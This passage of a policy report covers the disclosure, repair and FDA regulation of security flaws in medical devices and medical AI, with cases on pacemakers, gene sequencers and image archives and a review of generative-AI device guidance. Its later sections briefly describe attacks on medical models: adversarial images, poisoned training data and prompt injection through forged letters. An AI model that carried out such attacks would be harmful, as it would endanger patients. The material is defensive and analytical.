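As in these cases, outsiders may find a flaw in an AI model, the maker may dispute it, and hospitals may have to protect patients until a repair is ready. The repair is different, because retraining seldom removes a learned weakness completely. Distributing it could be easier, though, when the developer runs the model on its own computers.

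### A three-minute update for 465,000 pacemakers

In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. MedSec and an investment firm, Muddy Waters Capital, made the flaws public as part of a plan to profit from a fall in St. Jude's share price by short-selling, according to SecurityWeek's *St. Jude Medical Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers Over Security Vulnerabilities*. The two firms had not consulted St. Jude first, and St. Jude rejected the findings and sued them both, according to the security company Bitdefender.

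The FDA later confirmed that the pacemakers had security flaws. Someone with commercially available equipment could change a pacemaker's commands, which might drain the battery quickly or pace the heart wrongly, according to the agency's statement in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*. The agency knew of no patient harmed this way. Fornell (2017) reports that Abbott, which had bought St. Jude in January 2017, said an attack would need a highly complex set of circumstances.

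The FDA announced new firmware, the software built into the device, to repair the pacemakers on 29 August 2017, roughly a year after the researchers raised their concerns (The Washington Times, 2017). BioSpace's *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017) reproduces the FDA's notice. The new firmware requires any outside device to have authorisation before it can communicate with the pacemaker. SC Magazine reports that 465,000 pacemakers were affected in the United States and, citing the BBC, 745,000 worldwide.

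The FDA treated the update as a type of recall called a corrective action, according to another copy of the notice in iData Research's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Patients therefore kept their pacemakers, but they had to visit a clinic because nobody could install the firmware remotely. The update took about three minutes, according to IBTimes UK. Updating the devices of all 465,000 patients would therefore take more than 23,000 hours, not counting travel, appointments or staff time for checking the devices afterwards.

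The update was itself a risk, because it replaced the software in a device that some patients need to stay alive. If it failed partway, the pacemaker could lose its settings or stop working. At a hypothetical failure rate of one pacemaker disabled per 30,000 updates, updating every American patient would disable about 15 devices, to guard against an attack that nobody was known to have suffered. A doctor might reasonably advise one patient to have the update and another, whose heart would not beat properly without the device, to wait or to have it somewhere with emergency pacing available. Nobody has to make this choice when a flaw is fixed before release, because a failed update then only breaks a test unit.

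In April 2018 Abbott extended its pacemaker update to 11 families of implanted defibrillators (Mulero, 2018, *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*). Patients had more than 350,000 of these devices, according to JD Supra. Abbott said the update was planned and not a response to any new flaw. Some patients therefore waited almost eight months longer than others for related protection.

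### Telling the maker before the public

Under coordinated disclosure, MedSec would have reported the flaws privately and given St. Jude time to prepare the firmware. Because MedSec went public first, patients knew about the flaws for a year before the firmware was available. However, St. Jude disputed the findings even under public pressure, so it might have been slower still to act on a private report. The year's delay doesn't show which approach was better for patients, because nobody knows how the company would have responded to private disclosure.

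Outside researchers have trouble paying for work that no hospital or regulator has ordered, and short-selling gave MedSec a way to fund it. But a short-seller profits from an alarming report whether or not an attack is likely, and has no reason to wait for a repair.

A disclosure deadline can keep pressure on the maker without exposing patients immediately. Anthropic, which uses its AI models to look for flaws in other people's software, has given makers 90 days. For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, or until a repair is released if that comes sooner. A maker can ask for 14 more days if it is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days.

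After a fix comes out, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing the full technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. It may wait longer if installation is unusually complex.

Such periods suit software that updates itself over the internet, but they would not have suited the pacemakers, because every patient needed an appointment. A developer would also struggle to retrain and revalidate a diagnostic model in 30 days, though it might manage a temporary safeguard, such as a filter on incoming files. Anthropic's policy does allow for exceptionally complex repairs. It applies to open-source software and to closed products whose owners have authorised the research, so the maker of a closed medical device could still refuse to allow it.

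Some flaws also affect many makers. For example, the noise pattern disrupted several pathology foundation models, so telling the supplier of one model would not help customers of the others. Anthropic aims to notify all affected parties before it publishes a finding of this kind, but someone must first identify them.

This is difficult even with ordinary software. Paubox, which sells secure email to health care, describes a flaw in GDCM, a code library that many medical imaging tools use to read scans. Some organisations may not know they have the library, because it comes inside other products. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned about the flaw, the library's maintainer had neither released a fix nor answered the agency's attempts to coordinate one. At that point, each company that had built GDCM into a product would have had to find its own way to protect users.

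### An insider's lawsuit over gene sequencers

Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies sequencers with vulnerable software from February 2016 to September 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

Bloomberg Government's *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement* (2025) reports that the government accused Illumina of knowingly neglecting security when it designed, installed and monitored the software. The government also alleged that the company gave its product-security staff too little support and falsely said that it met security standards. SC Media reports that Illumina denied the accusations and said it settled to avoid further expense and uncertainty. The settlement therefore doesn't prove that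 the company knew of the flaws and sold the machines anyway.

A former Illumina director brought the case under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. TechNadu reports that the director's share was $1.9 million, nearly a fifth of the settlement. An outsider with a sequencer might discover a flaw in it, but would find it much harder to learn whether the company already knew about the flaw and had decided not to act. Employees can see this, and the reward gives them a reason to report it.

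The Act protects public money and does not directly protect patients. A private hospital that bought the same sequencer with its own funds would need a different legal claim, and a payment to the government does not fix the sequencers. An AI developer that falsely told a federal hospital it had tested its model against adversarial examples might face a similar lawsuit under the Act. It would be harder to prove that a company had falsely called its model "robust", because the word has no agreed threshold.

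The dates matter too, because if a company leaves a flaw in place for seven years, every machine it sells in that time is another one to repair.

### Hospitals guarding an image archive

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), from which doctors and AI models retrieve them. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026), a November post on a physician's blog, reported that the FDA had issued a Class 2 recall for one such system, made by Intelerad. An attacker could take over an administrator's session, change or delete patients' studies, and lock legitimate users out.

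The hospitals could go on using the software. Intelerad told them to enforce strict access controls while it developed patches. Only Intelerad could correct the flaw, but each hospital had to check who had administrator rights and restrict those rights.

Two GE HealthCare products had similar Class 2 recalls earlier in the year. One was an image viewer that could expose users' login details on hospital workstations (Iversen, 2026, *FDA classifies GE HealthCare imaging software correction as Class II recall*). The other was a CT system, with 24 units recalled over a flaw in how a connected server checked users' identities. The FDA attributed the flaw to the software's design (Iversen, 2026, *GE HealthCare recalls 24 Revolution Apex CT systems over cybersecurity vulnerability*).

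A flaw in an archive can expose an AI model that is otherwise well protected. An attacker with administrator rights could replace a scan with an adversarial example and wait for the model to analyze it. Hospitals that use hashes to detect tampering with images should store the hashes outside the archive, because an intruder might otherwise change both an image and its hash.

### Where the hundredfold claim came from

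Software engineers often say that a mistake costs 10 or 100 times more to fix late than early, which would make it easy to argue for searching medical AI before release. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traces the claim to a 1976 article by Barry Boehm and, mainly, to his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. The book drew on large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs, from a time when programmers still used punch cards. One of its charts shows the cost of a fix on a large project rising a hundredfold before the customer even receives the software.

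Nearly every later citation led back to that book or to Boehm's related papers. For example, a 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine sources as studies of the effect. Menzies and colleagues found that, of these, only Boehm's book was based on real project data. Four of the others were fictitious examples, and another was a pen-and-paper exercise.

The independent evidence was mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM reported that fixes on large projects cost over 100 times more after delivery, but they provided no data that anyone could check. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in one.

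Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time and the stages at which they introduced and removed each defect. This let the team compare how long defects introduced at the same stage took to find and fix at different later stages. The table shows median times.

| Stage at which the defect arose | Fixed at the first review | Fixed at the last stage measured |
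|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |

The threefold rise for planning defects was the largest, and the only one to pass the team's statistical tests. At the 90th percentile, the time that only a tenth of fixes exceeded, the largest increase was also threefold, so even the slowest repairs did not become drastically slower.

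These results are good evidence against a universal multiplier, but they don't rule out the effect in some kinds of project. Every team used the same development method, which has programmers inspect their work at each stage, and two of the researchers worked for the institute that created it. Most projects were also small, and half lasted 61 days or less. Menzies and colleagues accept that delay may matter more in very large or complex systems.

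A bigger limitation for medical products is that the data end before delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies found steep rises before delivery too, so the effect should have been visible. That is a fair reply about programming time, but it doesn't cover things such as clinic visits, which begin only after release and would never appear in a programmer's log.

Fifteen of the projects developed medical devices, but the researchers did not analyse them separately or give a figure for AI models. The older multipliers also come from conventional software. A developer deciding whether to search for flaws early therefore has to estimate the costs for its own product.

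### An invented example of who gains from searching early

Suppose a developer is about to release a product to 150 hospitals. A search that would find any serious flaw would cost $0.2 million, and the developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that one exists. Fixing it before release would cost $0.3 million. Fixing it afterwards would cost $2.5 million in total, with the developer paying $1 million and each hospital paying $10,000 for installation and checks. These figures are invented.

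If $p$ is the chance of a flaw, $L$ the cost of a late fix, $E$ the cost of an early one and $S$ the cost of the search, then searching saves money when

$$p(L-E) > S$$

| Whose costs count | Late fix ($L$) | Expected saving, $p(L-E)$ | Worth $0.2m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | $2.5m | 0.2 × (2.5 − 0.3) = $0.44m | Yes |
| The developer's only | $1m | 0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = $0.14m | No |

The developer does not search because searching would lose it $60,000 on average, even though it would save the hospitals $300,000 in total. A late fix costs the developer about three times as much as an early one, and costs everyone combined about eight times as much. The difference comes from the work done in the hospitals, and would exist even if late fixes were no harder to program.

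A legal duty to search would solve the problem by making the developer accept the $60,000 loss. A contract could also solve it. If the developer had to reimburse the hospitals in full, its expected saving would rise to $0.44 million and it would choose to search. It would break even if it had to repay $2,000 of each hospital's $10,000. Or the hospitals could cover the developer's loss by paying $400 each, much less than the $2,000 each expects to save, but any one hospital could refuse to pay and still benefit.

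A duty to search would waste money if flaws were rarer. At a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, searching saves all parties combined only $0.11 million on average, which is less than the search costs. The combined savings exceed the cost when the chance is above about 9 per cent, but the developer's own savings do so only above about 29 per cent. A duty or a contract is useful between those two figures. Cheaper late repairs also weaken the case for searching. If the FDA authorised some changes in advance, for instance, the developer might spend less on a late fix and have even less reason to look for flaws early.

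The example leaves out harm to patients, which could easily outweigh the rest. At a 5 per cent chance, the search would pay for itself if fixing a flaw early rather than late prevented an average of $1.8 million of harm. Harm to patients is also the main weakness in applying the procrastination principle to medicine, because people may be injured while everyone waits to see whether a problem arises.

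Real searches also miss flaws. If the search found only half of them, the saving for everyone at a 20 per cent chance would fall from $0.44 million to $0.22 million, barely more than the search costs. This matters especially for learned weaknesses, which adversarial testing can easily miss.

### Cheaper searches and a queue of repairs

AI is making it cheaper to search for ordinary software flaws. In the example, the developer would search even with no duty or contract requiring it once a search cost less than $0.14 million. Some companies already search routinely before release. *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that Google uses AI agents to scan every code change it deploys on its own infrastructure.

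The same tools find flaws in products that hospitals already use. In *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*, Bruce (2026) reported in October that Google said its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide, and that the flaw exposed sensitive data. The announcement did not name the vendor. Withholding the name keeps it from attackers while a repair is under way, but it also keeps hospitals from knowing whether they are affected.

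In late September, the Google-owned security company Wiz described an effort in which AI and human researchers look for weaknesses in public services and other organisations with few security staff. Luttwak and Nagli (2026), in *Scan for Good*, say it has led to repairs to hundreds of systems exposed to the internet. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI scanning tools found security gaps at rail operator and hospitals*, reports that the researchers had been able to get into a hospital's alert channel. Wiz checked its findings and worked with the affected organisations on repairs, which probably helps explain why so many systems were fixed.

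The security firm AISLE also says its AI found 38 flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for patient records. The account in BriefGlance's *AI Uncovers Critical Flaws in Health Software Used by 200 Million* (2026) reads like a company announcement, so its claims about the flaws' severity call for some caution.

Repairs have been much slower in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software. By 2 November 2026 its models had produced 37,966 findings. In the programme's public ledger, 4,866 flaws were with the software's maintainers and 217 were marked as fixed (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). The counts come from VulnCheck, a security company. One published entry concerns DHIS2, a program that health ministries use to collect data, but most entries have no particular connection with medicine.

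The figure of 217 probably understates the repairs. Anthropic counts 5,087 reported flaws and 629 repaired ones. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic includes every flaw for which a fix has come out, even if the maintainers never replied to the report, whereas VulnCheck counted only entries that the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the models, so neither is neutral. Maintainers had fixed only about 4 per cent of the reported flaws by VulnCheck's count, or 12 per cent by Anthropic's.

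Part of the backlog is new, as the ledger gained 4,613 entries between 8 September and 2 November, and many maintainers had had little time to respond. But only 15 more entries were marked as fixed in those eight weeks, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's figures also leave out repairs that companies in the programme make quietly to their own products.

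Anthropic agrees that people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws is now the bottleneck. Cheap AI searches can add to that work. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities and another six described minor ones. Skilled staff have to sort the results, so a developer that counts only the price of running the AI will underestimate the cost of a search.

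AI could in principle also write the repairs. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested this in 2026 (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*) by giving ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six serious, complicated flaws to fix. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did. Some passed the available tests but left the underlying cause in place. The test covered only six flaws, all of them difficult, and newer models may do better.

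Medical devices leave less room for such errors. A patch that unintentionally changes a pacemaker's timing could be more dangerous than the flaw it was meant to fix. Someone who knows the device would still have to review and test the patch before any patient received it.

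## US device law and the FDA's 2026 paper on generative AI

In the United States, a statute requires a company that wants to sell a medical device with internet-connected software to plan for security flaws before the FDA will let the device on the market. Most of the detail, and nearly everything specific to AI, is in FDA guidance, which a company may depart from if it can satisfy the law another way. When the FDA writes "should" in guidance, it means a recommendation, not a requirement.

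### What the maker of a connected device must do

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022. Since 29 March 2023, anyone who applies to sell a "cyber device" has had to show the FDA how it meets the section's security requirements. The FDA's main guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), defines a cyber device as one that contains software the applicant has validated, installed or authorised, can connect to the internet, and has some feature that could be vulnerable to attack. In the June 2025 edition, the FDA counted even a USB port as a way to connect. A mammogram classifier on a hospital server would almost certainly qualify.

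The applicant must give the FDA a plan to monitor and address flaws after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure. It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must make patches available on a regular cycle for known flaws that pose an unacceptable risk, and as soon as possible for critical ones. It must also supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device. A company that neglects its security processes or its patches commits a prohibited act, and the government can take it to court.

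A list of components would let a hospital check whether an imaging tool contains GDCM, the code library whose flaw had no fix when CISA warned about it. The list would be much less useful for detecting a weakness that a model learned in training. If two developers train the same open-source network, one on clean images and the other on poisoned ones, their lists of components could be identical.

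Section 524B doesn't mention AI or settle whether a weakness a model has learned counts as a vulnerability. Such a weakness probably does count, since an attacker can exploit it and the FDA treats attacks on models as a cybersecurity issue in later documents. The duty to patch is harder to apply, because adversarial training lowers an attack's success rate but not to zero. A developer and the FDA could reasonably disagree about how low the rate must be before the weakness is "addressed".

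The section also leaves some tasks unassigned. The maker has to make a patch available, but the section doesn't require hospitals to install it. Because the duties attach to applications, they don't cover a device that the FDA authorised in 2021 until its maker applies to change it.

### The February 2026 guidance on security

In its guidance of 3 February 2026, the FDA says that hospitals, patients, healthcare providers and manufacturers share responsibility for cybersecurity. It addresses its recommendations to manufacturers and tells them they are responsible for identifying risks both in their devices and in the systems where they expect the devices to run, including risks from a hospital's network or another company's cloud computers. A manufacturer can't inspect every customer's network, so the FDA advises it to design for the worst conditions it can expect, such as the least secure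 network a customer is likely to have.

The manufacturer starts with a threat model, working out how an attacker could get in and what harm could follow, and then chooses safeguards. In the 2023 edition of the guidance, the FDA suggested assuming that an attacker controls the hospital's network and can alter messages on it. Such an attacker could send an altered scan to an image classifier, so a developer who accepts the assumption can't dismiss adversarial examples on the ground that nobody could get one into the system.

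The FDA also wants manufacturers to describe how an attack could harm many patients at once. Its example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient. A weakness that a model learned in training could also harm many patients at once, because every hospital that runs the model has the same weakness.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers who decide to leave a known bug in place assess it a second time, as a security risk. A bug that appears only occasionally may be acceptable as an ordinary software risk, but an attacker who learns how to trigger it can make it happen continuously. The same reasoning applies to a classifier's errors. If a model misreads one scan in 10,000 because of a chance pattern of noise, that rate might be tolerable until someone works out how to add the pattern to any scan.

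The FDA asks for documents showing that each safeguard is in place and that the manufacturer has tested it. The 2023 edition described tests of the security requirements and the safeguards against each threat, searches for vulnerabilities, and penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. Test reports were to state how independent the testers were of the developers and how long the testing lasted.

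These methods were designed for code. One of them, fuzz testing, feeds a program malformed files to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. An adversarial example is a valid image file that the program processes normally. A classifier could therefore pass a thorough fuzz test and still be as vulnerable to adversarial examples as the three that Finlayson and colleagues attacked in 2018.

The FDA wants security "built in" to a device rather than "bolted on", partly because early design work may save the manufacturer from re-engineering the product later. The pathology experiments support this for weaknesses that a model learns, since adversarial training during development worked much better than the add-on that Wang and colleagues fitted to finished models.

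### The draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA addressed threats specific to AI in January 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which has about three pages on cybersecurity. It lists data poisoning and evasion, the attacks on training data and images described earlier. It also lists attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data, leaks of sensitive data, and deliberate efforts to make a model overfit, become biased or get worse over time. The list omits prompt injection, although some developers were already building medical products on language models.

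Under the draft, a developer would explain why its security tests suit the risks of its model and submit results from fuzz and penetration testing. It would also describe how it protects its data and how attackers could target the device's AI. The FDA set no minimum accuracy under attack. A developer could follow the draft closely without measuring how its classifier responds to projected gradient descent, unless a reviewer asked.

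Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the applicant shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA notes in the draft that the older device need not use AI, provided the new one raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. But an older program with no learned weaknesses would be a poor benchmark for how well a neural network should resist attack.

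The document still appears to be a draft in December 2026, nearly two years after its release. The copy on the FDA's website is headed "Draft – Not for Implementation". *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the American Medical Association (AMA) urged the agency to finish it. A radiologists' group objected that the draft encourages monitoring after sale but doesn't require it. Finishing the document would not make monitoring mandatory, because final guidance is also only a recommendation.

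### Whether a change control plan could carry a security repair

A developer who retrains a model to resist an attack may need the FDA's permission to release it. Under FDA guidance from 2017, a change made solely to strengthen cybersecurity needs no new 510(k) application if it has no other effect on the device. That covers many ordinary patches but is unlikely to cover adversarial training, because it can change a model's answers on scans that nobody has tampered with.

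A predetermined change control plan could avoid the delay. The developer submits the plan with its application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can later make those changes without applying again. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise them, according to a note by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The current guidance dates from August 2025. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that the FDA expects plans for generative AI to define how far a model's parameters may shift and to provide for notifying users and monitoring performance after the change.

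The results from the 2022 pathology study show how such a plan might work. Suppose a plan allowed a developer to retrain its classifier on adversarial examples as long as the score on unaltered slides fell by no more than 0.01 and the score under the strong attack reached at least 0.9. (These limits are invented.) The convolutional network for kidney cancer would pass, because adversarial training lowered its score on unaltered slides from 0.960 to 0.954 and raised its score under attack to 0.932. The one for stomach cancer would fail both conditions, because its score on unaltered slides fell from 0.782 to 0.754 and its score under attack reached only 0.595. Its developer would have to apply to the FDA or find a better repair.

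So a plan can cover a kind of repair that the developer foresaw. It needn't name the exact attack, since the developer could promise to add new adversarial examples as researchers publish them and to rerun the same tests. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer would be harder to include, because the change is so large that the FDA might want to see the evidence first. A developer that rents its model has no weights to retrain, so its plan can't include retraining, but it might cover a new filter or a move to another version of the supplier's model.

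The larger limitation is that a plan permits changes but doesn't require them. A developer with an authorised plan may still decide that a repair isn't worth the work of retraining and validation. A company that left security out of its original plan has to go back to the FDA to add it, and will probably do so only after someone has found a flaw.

### Clinical software that the FDA does not review

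All these rules depend on whether a product is a medical device. AI is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025). The FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for administrative work, such as scheduling and billing, or for general wellness information.

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the same Act also exempts some software that advises clinicians. The software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals from instruments. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The American Hospital Association (AHA) favours the exemption and argues that such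 recommendations are only one of many things a clinician considers.

A program that reads X-rays can't use this exemption because it analyses images. The product that summarises referral letters might well fall outside device law, either because it counts as an administrative tool or because the doctor can open the letter to check the summary. But the exemption rests on the assumption that a doctor can detect bad advice by checking its basis, and a doctor who sees only a tampered summary has no particular reason to open the letter.

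No federal agency reviews the security of software outside device law before a hospital uses it. Section 524B doesn't require the developer of such software to supply a list of components, plan for new flaws or issue patches. The developer decides how much to test, and the hospital has to ask for the results and put any promises in the contract. This gap is significant because language models that read letters and records are among the easiest medical systems to attack and among the least likely to need FDA authorisation.

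Device law applies indirectly to some of this software. The FDA warns that an attacker could compromise a non-device function to affect a device function, and asks device makers to account for this. If a summarising tool sent its output to an insulin-dosing program, the program's maker would have to treat the summaries as a possible route of attack. If the summaries went only to doctors, there might be no device maker to do this.

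### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The FDA states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't set out what evidence the agency will expect from applicants. The FDA also leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers. The law firm Covington says formal policy could take months or years. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance some years later.

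The answer affects few products so far. Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI, but Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives one apparent exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to talk to patients, while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. The two sources may define generative devices differently. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies with FDA applications, and it had pressed for several of the ideas in the FDA's paper since 2024.

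The paper starts from a grid. One axis rates how independently a function acts, from giving general information to acting with no supervision, and the other rates the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high, even though both are only information. The FDA might want more evidence for devices that are higher on the grid.

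Neither axis measures how easily someone could cause the wrong output on purpose. Two products that give the same advice on insulin would occupy the same square, even if one accepted data only from a sealed glucose meter and the other read letters from anyone. The FDA avoids this problem in its February guidance by asking manufacturers to scale their security documents to cybersecurity risk, not to other measures of risk. It notes that a device can have a large software risk and a small security risk, or the reverse. Any final policy would need to keep assessing security risk separately.

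### Testing a device as if it were a trainee doctor

The FDA paper's central idea is a "competency assessment". RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA cites two studies which found generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current rules. Those studies proposed borrowing from medical training, which uses licensing exams and supervised practice. A developer can't test every sentence that someone might type into a device, just as a medical school can't test a student on every patient the student will ever meet.

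The assessment would begin with benchmarking, meaning large numbers of tests away from patients. Innolitics lists ten elements from which developers would choose according to the device's use and risk. Four bear most directly on attacks:

| Element | What testers would probe | Use against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and boundaries | Adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation, conversations that drift off the subject | Tests resistance to hidden or manipulative instructions |
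| Uncertainty | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Might expose a poisoned belief, if a test covers that topic |
| Robustness | Repeated runs, rewording, changes in the order of inputs | Mostly finds accidental variation |
| Conduct of agents | Planning within safe limits, noticing faulty tools, human checks before irreversible actions | Can limit the harm after an attack succeeds |

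The entry on scope names prompt injection, which the January 2025 draft did not. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests, so a developer couldn't pass by making the model refuse anything unusual. However, the test as listed checks whether a device stays within its role, and a summariser that reports a false statement from a forged letter is still doing the job it was sold to do. Developers would need separate tests for that kind of attack, which survived Kearns's redesign most often.

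The FDA proposes no separate rules for agents, but asks whether they need extra evaluation and oversight. Requiring a person's approval before an irreversible action is sensible, provided the software around the model enforces the requirement, as it enforced the limits in Kearns's redesign.

None of the ten elements is specifically about poisoned training data, but in a summary prepared for its November 2024 advisory meeting, the FDA observed that developers of generative models typically can't know everything in such large data sets. Benchmarks are a weak substitute for that knowledge, since the models that Alber and colleagues poisoned scored about as well as clean ones.

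Testers would assess the finished product as hospitals will use it, including its filters and instructions, rather than the foundation model alone. This suits testing for prompt injection, because the same model can be safer in one product than in another. Developers would also set their test methods and pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). That would stop a company from choosing the pass mark after seeing its score, but it works less well for security, because any fixed list of attacks soon goes out of date.

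Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam for all developers, because reviewers could compare the scores. The FDA is aware that public benchmarks can leak into a model's training data. A reasonable compromise for adversarial testing would be to publish some attacks so that developers can prepare, while independent testers keep others secret and replace them regularly. The people or programs that mark the answers would have to be independent of both the developer and the model's supplier. An independent judge can still be unreliable, as Lee, Jang and Choi found when they used a language model as one.

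Clinical confirmation would follow benchmarking. A developer might run the device on past cases, or let it work silently alongside staff who don't see its answers. The developer might also have trained actors play patients, have clinicians assess real cases, or conduct a prospective study. The FDA doesn't expect every device to need a prospective study. Most of these methods use inputs given in good faith, so they provide little evidence about how the device handles deliberate attacks. Actors are the exception, since a developer could ask some of them to play patients who lie or paste in malicious messages.

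### Watching the device and the model beneath it

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes three forms of monitoring, which are repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics strongly supports the trade, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Its position resembles Zittrain's advice to release and improve. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more cautious, noting that some of the postmarket ideas may require new legal authority.

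For adversarial vulnerabilities, the argument depends on the form of monitoring. Imagine that a product writes 100,000 summaries, that attackers have tampered with 20 of the letters, and that clinicians review a random 1 per cent of the output. The chance that they see even one of the 20 bad summaries is

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18$$

They would also have to compare that summary with the original letter to notice the problem. Watching average performance would work no better, because 20 errors would be too few to stand out from the ordinary ones. Repeating the benchmarks with newly developed attacks is much more promising, since testers don't have to wait for a real attacker. But testers could also do the first round before release, when a failure harms nobody.

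Repeated tests matter most when the supplier changes the underlying model. One of the FDA's questions is about changes that the supplier starts and the device's developer doesn't control. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as ways to detect them. Innolitics suggests rerunning a standard test every night and negotiating the right to stay on one version. Staying on one version also has a security drawback, since a developer that kept GPT-5.2 would not have gained GPT-5.5's much better resistance to attacks.

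The developer still lacks information that only the supplier has. The FDA suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File, a confidential document that a supplier could choose to send to the agency. A developer could refer to the file in its own application, with the supplier's permission. The file might describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its safeguards, and any promise to announce updates. Accepting the file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model, and the developer, as the device's sponsor, would still have to show that its product was safe.

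The arrangement protects trade secrets, but if the supplier reported a weakness in its file, the FDA would know about it while the developer that had to build a safeguard might not. A better arrangement would require a supplier that uses the file to also tell affected developers about serious weaknesses. Filing is also voluntary, and the FDA recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose". A supplier with millions of ordinary customers may not think the medical market is worth the effort. European law, by contrast, puts some duties directly on the suppliers of general-purpose models.

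### What industry, clinicians and lawyers told the FDA

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health-care providers and device companies and gave the agency conflicting advice.

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Hospitals had already argued, in response to an earlier FDA request, that monitoring was the makers' job. The argument is convenient for hospitals, but it is mostly right about adversarial testing, which requires access and skills that few hospitals have. It is less convincing for monitoring,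 because only the hospital sees what arrives in its post and what happens to the patient. A developer that rents its model may also be less well equipped than the argument assumes.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents a much broader set of interests, including device makers, foundation-model suppliers and health systems. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports a grid based on independence and consequences but requests clearer criteria and worked examples, so that two companies don't classify similar devices differently. The Chamber worries that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design for the categories rather than the risk. It also asks the FDA to decide whether software is a device, including under section 520(o), before applying the grid.

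The Chamber objects to the word "competency", which could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of performance on particular tasks under defined conditions of intended use. Such tests would be easier to interpret, but they might omit attacks such as a letter with hidden instructions, because nobody intends a device to read one. The FDA's February guidance handles this better by treating the exploitation of known vulnerabilities as a reasonably foreseeable failure. The Chamber doesn't argue against adversarial testing, and a task-based assessment could include it if the FDA made that explicit.

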